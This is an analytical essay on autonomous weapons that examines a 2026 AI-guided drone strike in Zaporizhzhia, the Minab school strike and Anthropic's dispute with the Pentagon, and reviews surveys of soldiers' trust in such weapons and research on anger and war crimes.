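The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is the clearest reported case of an autonomous weapon killing people who were not lawful targets. Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026) reports that Russian operators programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station, hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

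There is fairly good evidence that nobody was steering the drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that they had cameras but no antennas, and that none of the group of about six transmitted a radio signal. Investigators also found small Nvidia computers inside such drones. Ukrainian officials say the computer in the fatal drone was not encrypted, so they could read the terrain images it used to navigate and the code listing the objects it was to attack. But they showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, not the one that killed the three civilians, and all the technical findings come from Ukraine, which has an interest in the story. Nvidia confirmed only that the photographs showed its product.

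If the account is right, people chose the place and the kind of object, and the software chose the individual object. That gave the software much less freedom than the drones near Bakhmut reportedly had. Under the Pentagon's definitions, an advocate might argue that the operators had selected a specific target group, which would make the drone semi-autonomous.

The drone was heading for a propane tank and flew into a wall, a navigation error that a human pilot or a simple autopilot could also have made. As far as anyone knows, its software did not classify the student as a soldier or as anything else. A perfect flight would not have made the attack lawful. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. Unless the station was serving the Russian army's enemies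 in some way that nobody has reported, the worst error was the operators' choice of target, since even a drone with a false alarm rate of zero would have blown up a propane tank beside people buying petrol.

Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone had learned to track objects in virtual reality. Training in simulation is cheap and safe, but a real street may contain a wall that the simulation left out. Nobody has shown that this caused the crash, though it is the kind of failure to expect when software is used somewhere unlike its training data.

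### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike*. Other counts are higher. People chose the target and gave the missile its coordinates, so it was not acting as an autonomous weapon.

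The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school stood next to an Iranian naval base and had once been part of it. Officers at US Central Command worked out the coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies largely on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry.

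People may also have had a more direct chance to notice the error. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software carried warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the officials did the opposite of what automation bias predicts, because they overrode the software's warnings instead of deferring to them.

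AI's role is less certain. The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Maven had Anthropic's model Claude built into it at the time. But the base in Minab was a fixed site, and former military leaders told Semafor that it had probably been on a list that officers compiled over decades (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Human reviewers would normally have looked at the site again in the last day or two before the attack. Bloomberg's later investigation, which Shrivastav summarises, named reliance on AI as one cause, along with old data, a rushed process and deep cuts to the teams that protect civilians.

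Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings, but it had not done so when Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack in July, or by late November. Until it does, it is fair to say that a human decision did not protect the children, but not that AI picked their school.

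The pace of the campaign may explain part of the failure. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's pace averages one target every 86 seconds, though each could get more time than that because many reviewers work in parallel and officers had prepared some of the targets years before. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. The US military has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first large AI targeting project, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.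 Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called the use of outdated data a failure to take all feasible precautions.

The Minab strike gives supporters of autonomous weapons an argument. A Tomahawk that follows coordinates will hit whatever is there, but one with a camera and software that recognised a playground might have turned away. Kramer reports that some experts want future weapons to have AI for this reason. This is a good argument for software that can cancel an attack people have ordered. Software with only that power would leave the decision to attack with people, and its false alarms would spare buildings instead of destroying them. Information about the school was public, since it had its own website, and some targeting experts propose an even simpler check, in which software compares the target list with public maps and sends anything odd to a person.

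### How often people are wrong

Nobody has a good general figure for how often soldiers attack the wrong target. The best records are of attacks on their own side, because armies count their own dead carefully. *Who Goes There* (1993), by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, reports that American fire killed 35 Americans in the 1991 Gulf War, about a quarter of the Americans who died in battle. According to the same report, the traditional estimate for earlier wars, about 2%, was much too low.

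The quarter is a share of American deaths, not an error rate. The Iraqi army killed very few Americans, so the Americans' own mistakes made up a large part of a small total. If the Iraqis had fought more effectively, the share would have fallen without anyone shooting more carefully. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many times American crews had a friendly vehicle in their sights and how often they fired at it.

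Records of attacks on civilians have a similar gap. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026) cites leaked Pentagon documents, according to which 90% of the people killed in one American campaign with piloted drones in Afghanistan were not the primary targets. Some of these people were presumably fighters travelling with the intended target, and some were civilians. The documents do not reliably separate the two groups, so the figure does not show how many of them were lawful targets.

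Individual cases show more clearly how people come to attack the wrong target. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew were looking for a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had occupied. Their targeting system had first pointed them at an empty field, so they searched for something that matched a verbal description and settled on the hospital. When the system later pointed to the correct building, they kept the hospital as their target. In August 2021 the crew and analysts of a piloted drone followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours because they believed its driver was preparing a bombing. He was an aid worker loading water containers. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general blamed poor communication and confirmation bias,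 in which people interpret new evidence to fit what they already believe.

The Kabul crew were in no danger and had most of a day to look, so neither fear for their own lives nor lack of time can explain their mistake. This weakens Arkin's argument from self-protection, since for twenty years drone crews have not had to protect themselves either. Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied classified records for the US military, found in 2013 that strikes by piloted drones in Afghanistan over one year had been ten times as likely to harm civilians as strikes by crewed aircraft. The two may have flown different kinds of mission, and Lewis thought better training could help the drone crews. Still, this evidence contradicts the common assumption that a calm crew with a good camera would be more accurate. The assumption that an autonomous drone will be more accurate also needs to be checked against evidence.

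The Kabul case also supports Arkin because software that did not start from a theory about the driver would not have spent eight hours looking for evidence to support it. The software might have classified the containers as explosives in the first minute, or it might never have done so.

### Anthropic's refusal

The lack of evidence became a political issue in February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons, by which it meant weapons with the human out of the loop.

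Amodei gave the reasons in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and did not say they were wrong in themselves. But he argued that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", so supplying them would endanger American soldiers and civilians. He also said that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the judgement that trained troops show every day, and that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

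A Pentagon spokesman replied that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. President Trump then told federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. AI was nonetheless part of the attack on Iran that began the next day, according to *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026).

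A company that calls its own product too unreliable for a customer is arguing against its short-term interest, which gives the claim some weight. But the statement contained no error rates, and Claude's unreliability is poor evidence about a drone that dives at propane tanks, because Claude is a large general model and the drone runs a small recognition program. That unreliability matters more for a future weapon in which a general model would interpret orders, assess intelligence and assign targets to a swarm. Unlike Heyns's objection, Amodei's is meant to lapse if somebody shows that the models have become reliable and builds the safeguards.

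### The comparison nobody has made

Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, according to specialists cited in *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, on the website of Argentina's national defence university (UNDEF). The figures appear to come from a 2024 Bloomberg report on US Army exercises, which also said that the software's score fell below 30% in snow. They fit what is known about how such software performs in unfamiliar conditions. But they are old by the standards of this technology, they come from exercises, and a single percentage for "correct" combines missed targets with false alarms. In the worked example, software that missed 40% of the combatants but never marked anyone else would pose no danger to civilians.

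The most important comparison would be between an autonomous weapon and a person with the same sensors and software, both searching for the same kind of target in the same kind of place while an enemy tries to deceive them. Nobody has published such a comparison from combat. Trials on a range leave out the deception and most of the civilians. Accident reports, such as those on the Patriot, describe only failures and do not count the times a machine or crew correctly held fire. Comparing a new drone with the crew in Kabul would unfairly favour the drone, because people remember that crew only because it was wrong.

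An army could get much closer to a direct comparison of machines and people without letting a machine kill anybody. It could run the targeting software on piloted drones, disconnected from the weapon, and record each time the software would have attacked. Investigators could then compare those records with the pilots' decisions. Engineers already test self-driving cars in a similar way, with a person at the wheel. If the pilots saw the software's proposals on only half of the flights, the test would also measure automation bias.

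The hard part would be finding out whether the pilot or the software was right. After an attack, investigators have to establish whether the dead man was a combatant, and armies have often counted men killed in strikes as fighters unless evidence showed otherwise. When neither attacks, there is no body to examine, and the man walks away with his shovel or rifle. Investigators would need people on the ground or long recordings of where he went next, and they would never resolve some cases. They could at least report unresolved cases separately instead of counting anyone killed in them as an enemy fighter.

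## Whether soldiers trust autonomous weapons on their own side

A soldier who fights beside an autonomous drone will seldom know how often it attacks the wrong target, and his officers may not know either. He still has to decide whether to trust it behind him. Several researchers have asked soldiers about such weapons, but they asked different questions and used words like "trust" in different senses.

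Suppose a platoon spends the night in a farmhouse while an armed drone searches the wood in front. The sergeant may be confident, in the ordinary sense, that his platoon will hold the house and survive. He may trust the drone, meaning that he relies on it to do its job, for example by posting no sentry on that side. He may approve of the army's decision to send it. The drone's software may also give a confidence score of 78% that a shape among the trees is an enemy vehicle.

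A soldier can easily have one of these four things without the others. The sergeant may rely on the drone completely and still expect to die because the enemy has more artillery. He may think the army should never have bought it, but use it tonight because he has nobody to spare as a sentry. He may ignore the software's 78% score because he has seen it give cows the same score.

### Calibrated trust

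Soldiers have calibrated trust in a machine when their trust matches its reliability at the task. If a drone detects 95 out of 100 intruders in an open field by day but only 60 in a wood at night, a sergeant with calibrated trust relies on the drone in the field and posts a sentry by the wood. A sergeant who trusts it too much is prone to automation bias. Samotin (2026), who ran an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, calls the opposite fault "algorithm aversion", a premature distrust of what a machine reports. A sergeant with this fault leaves a reliable drone unused and sends a soldier instead.

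Trust can be low and still be calibrated, as when a soldier places no trust in a useless drone. An army therefore cannot tell from a rise in trust that its training has worked unless it also knows how reliable the weapon is.

### What Australian cadets would serve beside

In early 2019, Galliott and Wyatt surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy about going into combat in a team that included robots. They described four levels of autonomy and asked the trainees whether they would deploy with robots at each level (*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2020).

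| What the robot does | Cadets unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy beside it |
|---|---|
| Nothing by itself, since an operator controls every function | 3.3% |
| Some preprogrammed functions, under human control | 6.0% |
| Decides on force by preset rules, in a set area | about 32% |
| Decides on force independently | about 47% |

Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a "significant majority" would be unwilling to deploy beside a fully autonomous weapon, but by their own figures, fewer than half were. The share who were unwilling or somewhat unwilling was 41.9% in the navy, 48.2% in the army and 50% in the air force. Weighting each service by its share of the sample (22%, 45% and 33%) gives about 47% overall.

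A note on the third robot puts the share of army cadets who "expressed discomfort" at almost 52%. That figure includes the 16.4% who were unsure, so it probably counts undecided cadets as opponents, even though they hadn't refused. Nearly half the cadets were reluctant to serve beside a fully autonomous weapon, and only 13.2% were willing without reservation.

The answers about the third robot may matter more. Galliott and Wyatt call it semi-autonomous, but it decides on force by preset rules within a set area. That makes it close to the ten-minute drone, which is an autonomous weapon by most definitions. A slim majority of the cadets, 51.7%, were willing or somewhat willing to deploy beside it, and about one in six were unsure. So the cadets' reluctance depended a good deal on how much autonomy they imagined the machine would have.

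The cadets' answers also depended on the word "robot". Twenty-seven cadets were reluctant to deploy beside a robot even if a person controlled all its functions. As Galliott and Wyatt point out, these cadets would be unlikely to refuse to join a unit whose vehicles had remote-controlled gun turrets. Nearly all the cadets were between 18 and 24, and they were answering in a classroom about a hypothetical war.

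The survey also asked how much thirteen possible risks affected the cadets' willingness to deploy. More than 86% rated the accuracy of targeting as important, and 83% rated safety as important. Loss of human control came next at 75.5%, well ahead of accountability at 59.4%. Only 45.4% thought damage to unit cohesion was important. Galliott and Wyatt suggest that the cadets worried more about a weapon escaping human control than about who would answer for it, since officers already have to think about accountability.

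These ratings don't explain who refused, however. Fewer than 2% of the cadets rated accuracy unimportant or somewhat unimportant, so both the willing and the unwilling must have cared about it. The two groups may have differed in whether they believed the machine would be accurate.

When the cadets also rated possible benefits, between 83% and 89% thought it important that such weapons might reduce harm to Australian forces, allies and civilians. Fewer than 12% said this about harm to enemy soldiers. So even if soldiers came to trust a weapon completely, their trust would be poor evidence that it spared enemies who were trying to surrender.

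Attitudes may differ in a smaller army. Talves and Spreen's *Artificial Intelligence in Military Technology* (2025) includes a chapter on what soldiers think from "a small country perspective", that of Estonia. According to CISS's *Book Review*, the book's part on the Estonian forces argues that culture, public trust and politics, as well as the technology itself, affect whether an army adopts AI. A country with few soldiers has a strong reason to want machines that can replace them, but it is also less able to absorb losses if one of those machines attacks its own side.

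### Seventy-five per cent sure

Between December 2023 and September 2024, American researchers gave four questionnaires to people who had just taken part in field exercises, most of them US soldiers (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, 2025). Eighty-eight people wrote answers to open questions about fully autonomous weapons, and 140 rated statements about robots on the battlefield. Twenty-two stated how confident an AI system would have to be before they acted on its report. Another ten answered a pilot questionnaire comparing strict and loose rules on opening fire.

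Some soldiers said they would never use a fully autonomous weapon, while others would let AI identify and attack targets by itself. Soldiers were generally more comfortable with AI that only detected or watched things. They expected autonomous weapons to make their units deadlier and reduce their workload, but did not think of them as comrades. Some answers implied that soldiers would have to stay near the machine and watch it closely, which would give them one more thing to guard.

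Respondents wanted the weapon to tell friend from foe correctly at least 90% of the time. Some wanted it to recognise friendly troops and civilians every time, with no chance of friendly fire. Yet the required confidence score averaged 70–80% among the 22 soldiers who stated one.

If the scores are accurate, the software misidentifies a quarter of the objects it scores at exactly 75%. A soldier who acts on any score above 75% will be wrong less often, about one time in eight if the scores are spread evenly between 75% and 100%. Some of the misidentified objects would be rocks or wrecks, but that error rate should still worry anyone who insists on zero friendly fire.

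The two demands appear in different questionnaires, so they may have come from different people. The soldiers were also asked about several stages of an attack, and pointing a camera at something reasonably requires much weaker evidence than shooting it. They may have expected to check the target with their own eyes. Mezzacappa and colleagues warn that the average is uncertain because there were only 22 respondents.

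A score of 80% is also of little use unless it is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the objects with that score really are what the software reports. Recognition software is often poorly calibrated in places that look unlike its training images, so a soldier who waits for 80% there may be acting on identifications that are right closer to half the time.

The demand for zero friendly fire is also a problem because no soldier could confirm from experience that a drone meets it. If a drone has a probability *p* of attacking its own side on each mission, the chance that *n* missions pass without such an attack is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. A drone that attacked its own side on one mission in ten would still have a 4% chance of flying thirty missions in a row without doing so. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand with similar confidence, a unit would need about 3,000 missions without an attack.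 A platoon may therefore never learn how often its drone attacks its own side, though it can learn within weeks whether the battery lasts.

Soldiers therefore depend on other people's records. Those surveyed wanted to know how the system identified friend and foe, and how often it had succeeded and failed on similar missions. Mezzacappa and colleagues recommend also giving commanders the results of tests by independent testers. This would help soldiers match their trust to the weapon's reliability, even if they ended up trusting it less.

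### Drones that broke

The same laboratory has tried to measure trust during realistic trials. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events with 114 soldiers, ranging from a table-top war game to live fire. One platoon used an armed drone in a mock battle, and eleven of its members filled in questionnaires before training, after training and after each set of missions.

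At the live-fire event, eighteen soldiers flew drones that dropped practice rounds on fixed targets, and the exercise ended when all three drones broke. Six others trained with an armed four-legged robot, but it malfunctioned, and only four of them adjusted its sights and completed a round of practice.

Anyone who distrusted those machines afterwards had good reason. Soldiers in the laboratory's other survey also worried about batteries, bad weather and lost connections, because they judge the whole weapon, not just its software. But these breakdowns reveal little about autonomy, since a broken rotor would disable a piloted drone too.

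The questionnaire asked soldiers to compare the machine with a "battle buddy" on matters such as giving covering fire and avoiding friendly fire. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions that people answer in similar ways. One group concerned whether the machine worked and followed the plan, another whether it was dangerous, and another how it compared with a soldier. The last group made little sense, because questions that expressed trust counted against it. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire "may not be a clear measure of trust", perhaps partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

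The paper explains how the researchers collected the data but does not report whether trust rose or fell as soldiers used the weapons. The before-and-after questionnaires could eventually show this, but only if the researchers can establish what the answers mean.

### Officers who approve of what they do not trust

Senior officers may support a system they don't trust. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare future generals and admirals. The officers read about an AI system that either made battlefield decisions or helped set strategy, overseen by either people or machines. A comparison group read a version without these details. All the officers then rated their trust in the system and their support for it from one to five.

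The officers trusted AI least when it set strategy under machine oversight, 18.8% less than the comparison group. Of the four uses, they most supported AI that made battlefield decisions under machine oversight, but they trusted it significantly less than they supported it. Lushenko calls this gap a "trust paradox" and suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept a kind of war that goes against their preferences.

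An officer who supports buying a weapon more strongly than she trusts it isn't necessarily contradicting herself. She may expect engineers to improve it before anyone has to use it, or she may want it because the enemy already has one. The two ratings also measure different things, so a four for support can't be compared directly with a three for trust. But her superiors may mistake her support for evidence that the weapon works.

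Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports another experiment from October 2023 on which features of a system affect officers' trust in it. Nearly a hundred officers each rated nine imaginary systems, which a computer assembled at random from features such as purpose, precision, degree of autonomy and effect on casualties. He converted the ratings to a scale from zero to one.

Officers' average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with people. It was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise, and it fell further when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from a strike system with no human to hold accountable. Average trust in fully autonomous systems was still slightly above the middle of the scale, so full autonomy made these officers warier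 but did not make them reject a system outright.

Civilian casualties affected trust more than autonomy did. Moving from the lowest number of casualties to the highest lowered trust by 0.31, while moving from shared control to full autonomy lowered it by 0.09. Part of this difference comes from the range Lushenko chose, which ran from almost no civilian casualties to a very large number. A smaller range would probably have produced a smaller effect.

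The officers also trusted systems more when international rules governed them. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one perceives that it will reliably perform as expected, but rules on their own don't make software more reliable. The officers may have assumed that regulated systems had passed better tests. They may also have been expressing approval, in which case his experiment measured a mixture of trust and approval.

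It is also unclear what kind of AI the officers had in mind, because they read only that the US Army had adopted a new "AI-enabled military technology" in a large war, and what its features were. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko treats the results as evidence about AI that helps leaders decide strategy, but in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he applies them to AI weapons on the battlefield. The ratings of autonomous strike systems are the most relevant to autonomous weapons.

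Lushenko repeated the experiment in November 2023 with nearly 500 cadets training at American universities to become officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to work with systems that often misidentified targets, especially if those systems contributed a lot to the mission. The cadets had read how accurate each system was, so those who accepted a less accurate one may have understood its faults well enough but given less weight to the people it would hit by mistake. If so, better information about reliability would not correct what looks like excessive trust.

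### A pilot overhead

The most heated argument about soldiers' trust in drones concerns aircraft that people fly remotely, so it bears only indirectly on autonomous weapons. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider asked about 450 American troops, whose job is to call in air strikes or help direct them from the ground, which aircraft they would want in various situations. When the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high, almost 90% preferred an aircraft with a pilot on board.

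*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) distinguishes confidence, the belief that a drone can complete a mission, from trust, the willingness to use it for one. Macdonald and Schneider had suggested that ground troops wanted a pilot with "skin in the game", who shared some of their danger. Jon Askonas and Colby Howard objected in *War on the Rocks* that none of the people Macdonald and Schneider quoted had mentioned actual experience with drones.

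Macdonald and Schneider looked for an effect of experience. On average, only 20% of the air missions their respondents had directed involved drones. Those with more drone experience were slightly more likely to prefer drones, but the difference could easily have been chance. Those who had more contact with drone pilots, in person or by phone, were about twice as likely to prefer drones, but this difference also fell short of statistical significance.

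Several drone pilots and their colleagues replied in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018) that troops' behaviour contradicted Macdonald and Schneider's survey. During the battle for Sirte, in Libya, more than 70% of Reaper drone strikes were close enough to friendly forces to risk injuring them, and some hit targets within 25 metres of them. By Macdonald and Schneider's definition, troops who asked for such strikes trusted the drone. Anderson and colleagues add that some respondents were observers not certified to direct air strikes, and that the survey dated from 2014 and early 2015, before much of the fighting that made drones familiar.

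The crews who defend the Reaper are right that troops who truly distrusted drones would be unlikely to call in a drone strike 25 metres from themselves. But the survey measured which aircraft troops would rather have, not whether they would use a drone. A Reaper carries smaller weapons than most fighters and can watch a street for hours, so a soldier might choose it in a crowded city and still wish that its pilot were overhead. The crews also have an interest in the Reaper's reputation, though that doesn't affect the distances they report.

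The reasons behind the preference matter more for autonomous weapons than the preference itself. Paul Scharre argued in an article carried by the think tank CNAS (2018) that better engineering could answer many of the troops' concerns. Drone pilots have a narrow "soda straw" view of the ground, for instance, which a better drone could widen. An autonomous drone could satisfy soldiers who mainly want good sensors and small warheads. But for soldiers who want someone who understands their situation and answers the radio, it would be worse than a fighter or a Reaper, because nobody would be flying it. The survey can't separate these reasons, since both of the choices it offered had human pilots.

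### Whether confidence can justify a weapon

A weapon that made soldiers feel safer would do them some good even if it did nothing else, because fear is a form of suffering. A soldier who believes that a weapon is guarding the nearby woods may also get some sleep. These benefits might count in the weapon's favour even if the belief is false.

But soldiers act on such beliefs. Suppose the drone above the farmhouse misses one intruder in five on wet nights, and the sergeant thinks it misses one in a hundred. Because he trusts the drone, he posts no sentry. If ten intruders come through the wood on wet nights over the winter, the drone will miss about two of them, and nobody will be awake to notice.

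Civilians have even less to gain than soldiers from false confidence in a weapon. An officer who wrongly believes that a drone can tell a farm trailer from a rocket launcher will release it closer to a village, which puts the people there at greater risk. If Simpson and Müller are right that an army may not raise the risk to civilians to protect its soldiers, it certainly may not do so merely to reassure those soldiers.

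Armies have arguably always encouraged more confidence than the facts support, often with good results. This works when a belief can help to make itself true. A platoon that expects to hold a ridge is more likely to hold it, because each soldier stays in place if he thinks the others will. Trusting a drone doesn't improve its ability to recognise a trailer, although soldiers who trust a machine may take better care of it.

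Soldiers also have a right to the truth about weapons that could kill them. They can rarely refuse to serve beside a machine, so knowing its faults may be their only protection. An officer who exaggerates the machine's reliability to calm them takes away that protection.

Soldiers' trust therefore counts in a weapon's favour only when it is justified, and even then it matters less than the lives at stake. If two weapons are equally safe for civilians, an army has a good reason to choose the one its soldiers rightly trust. That reason won't persuade anyone who thinks a person must decide every killing, because soldiers' trust in a weapon doesn't change what happens to the person it kills.

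Mistaken distrust also matters, because soldiers lose the protection of a reliable weapon if they don't use it. Galliott and Wyatt warn that a unit is likely to ignore a machine it does not trust or leave it behind. They recommend introducing cadets to autonomous systems early in their training. This is sensible if the exercises show cadets where the weapons fail as well as where they succeed. Exercises in which everything works would build trust faster, but soldiers would then discover the weapons' limits in combat.

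### How to find out

None of these studies measured how confident soldiers are when they fight beside a weapon that chooses its own targets. An army could start to measure this in an exercise with simulated munitions. Every platoon would work with drones that behaved the same way, but researchers would tell half the platoons that a pilot was choosing the targets and the other half that software was. Any difference in confidence would then come from the soldiers' beliefs about autonomy, not from differences between the drones. This deception would be indefensible in a real battle, but after an exercise the researchers could explain it.

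A study in combat would need a different design. An army that had already tested an autonomous drone and decided to use it could rarely supply every unit at once, so it could draw lots to decide which platoons got it first. Other platoons would get the same drone with a pilot, and a third group would wait. Drawing lots matters because commanders otherwise tend to give new weapons to their best units, which may be more confident to begin with.

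The study would have to be large. Soldiers in a platoon influence each other, so the platoon's average is a better unit of comparison than each soldier's answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 64 platoons in each group. Three groups of that size, with 30 soldiers to a platoon, would include almost 6,000 people, and with fewer platoons researchers could reliably detect only larger differences.

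Before each mission, soldiers would privately estimate their chance of returning unhurt and the chance that the drone would fail. Researchers would then record whether it failed. If soldiers predicted failure on 5% of missions and the drone failed on 20%, they trusted it too much. Because soldiers might give the answers they think their officers want, researchers should also record what the soldiers do, such as how many sentries they post and whether they leave the drone behind.

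Soldiers who are killed cannot rate their confidence in a drone, and the badly wounded may leave the study. If researchers compared only the soldiers who remained, a drone that failed disastrously might therefore seem to reassure its users. The study would have to follow the wounded into hospital and report deaths alongside the confidence ratings. It would also have to count attacks on civilians and friendly troops, since soldiers might feel safer beside a drone that fired at everything.

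If soldiers' confidence rose as much with piloted drones as with autonomous ones, the increase would come from having a drone overhead, and it would give the army no reason to remove the pilot. But jamming could keep piloted drones from flying. Platoons with autonomous drones might then be the only ones with cover, and their confidence would count in favour of autonomy, provided the drones were as reliable as the soldiers believed.

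## What fear, anger and pity do to the soldier who kills

An autonomous drone may steady the soldiers beside it, but it feels nothing itself. Arkin considers this an advantage, because frightened or angry soldiers sometimes kill people they have no right to kill. Paul Scharre, quoted in Article 36's *War criminality* (2022), describes the hope that such weapons "wouldn't get angry or scared" and would "take emotion out of the equation".

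The case for autonomous weapons depends more on soldiers' anger than on their fear, because remote control can reduce fear while leaving a human in charge. In January 2005 the photographer Chris Hondros was with an American patrol in Tal Afar, in northern Iraq, when a car kept driving towards it at dusk. The soldiers feared a suicide bomber and opened fire, killing a couple who were driving home with their children in the back seat. An autonomous robot could have let the car come closer, but so could a soldier steering a robot from behind a wall. Anger is harder to remove, because a pilot who has lost a friend can be furious even when completely safe.

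### What troops in Iraq admitted

Arkin's main evidence is a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, the fourth report of its Mental Health Advisory Team. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines between August and October 2006. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, which meant damaging Iraqis' property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Troops with high levels of anger, a lot of combat experience or signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to admit this as troops without them. Arkin adds that troops who had lost a member of their team committed more violations.

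He also takes these answers from the report:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

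Those who "did not agree" probably include the undecided. The published figures also conflict. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports on the same 1,320 soldiers, but in its table only 44% would report a comrade for injuring or killing a civilian, while Arkin's figure implies 55%. It also reports that 13% of soldiers admitted to property damage, which is more than the 10% of troops who supposedly admitted to any mistreatment. Different ways of counting skipped questions might explain these differences. The figures are good enough to show that mistreatment was common, but not to measure it precisely.

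The mistreatment in these figures consists of broken property, blows and kicks, not killing, so the survey cannot show how often anger led anyone to shoot a civilian. Silence about a comrade's crime is also poor evidence of what emotion does in combat, since a soldier can decide calmly, over several weeks, to protect a friend. Exhaustion from long tours does not explain the silence either, because the marines were less willing to report than the soldiers, whose tours were about twice as long according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

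### What the survey can show about causes

Anger may lead a soldier to kick a prisoner. Or a roadside bomb may both make him angry and bring him into a village where he has the chance to kick someone, without the anger causing the kick. He may also be angry because he kicked someone. If a survey covers the bomb, the anger and the kick all at once, researchers cannot tell from it which explanation is right.

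Warner and colleagues surveyed 421 soldiers from one brigade in 2008. Soldiers with symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had about four times the odds of having mistreated civilians or their property. This association disappeared once they adjusted for combat exposure, depression, time outside the base, age, rank and similar factors, but the association with combat exposure remained. Each extra point on a 45-point scale of combat exposure was associated with about 7% higher odds of mistreatment, so the odds nearly doubled with ten extra points (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 2). However, only 28 soldiers admitted mistreatment. The analysis also did not include anger, so it cannot show whether combat leads to mistreatment by making soldiers angry.

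*Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War* (Wilk, Bliese and colleagues, 2013) measured aggression, which is close to anger. Aggression had the strongest association with unethical conduct, with a coefficient of 0.30, compared with 0.14 for witnessing atrocities, 0.13 for fighting and 0.04 for PTSD. This fits Arkin's view, but some of the unethical conduct, such as kicking a civilian, is itself aggressive, so the two measures partly overlap.

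Anger probably causes some war crimes, but that doesn't mean armies must replace angry soldiers with machines. Training is an alternative, although Arkin doubts that it can do enough. Warner and colleagues tested a training session of 60 to 90 minutes, in which officers and sergeants showed their own troops clips from films such as *Platoon* and discussed them.

| Soldiers who | Before training | After training |
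|---|---|---|
| Had needlessly damaged property | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Had needlessly hit or kicked a civilian | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing a civilian | 41.6% | 64.4% |

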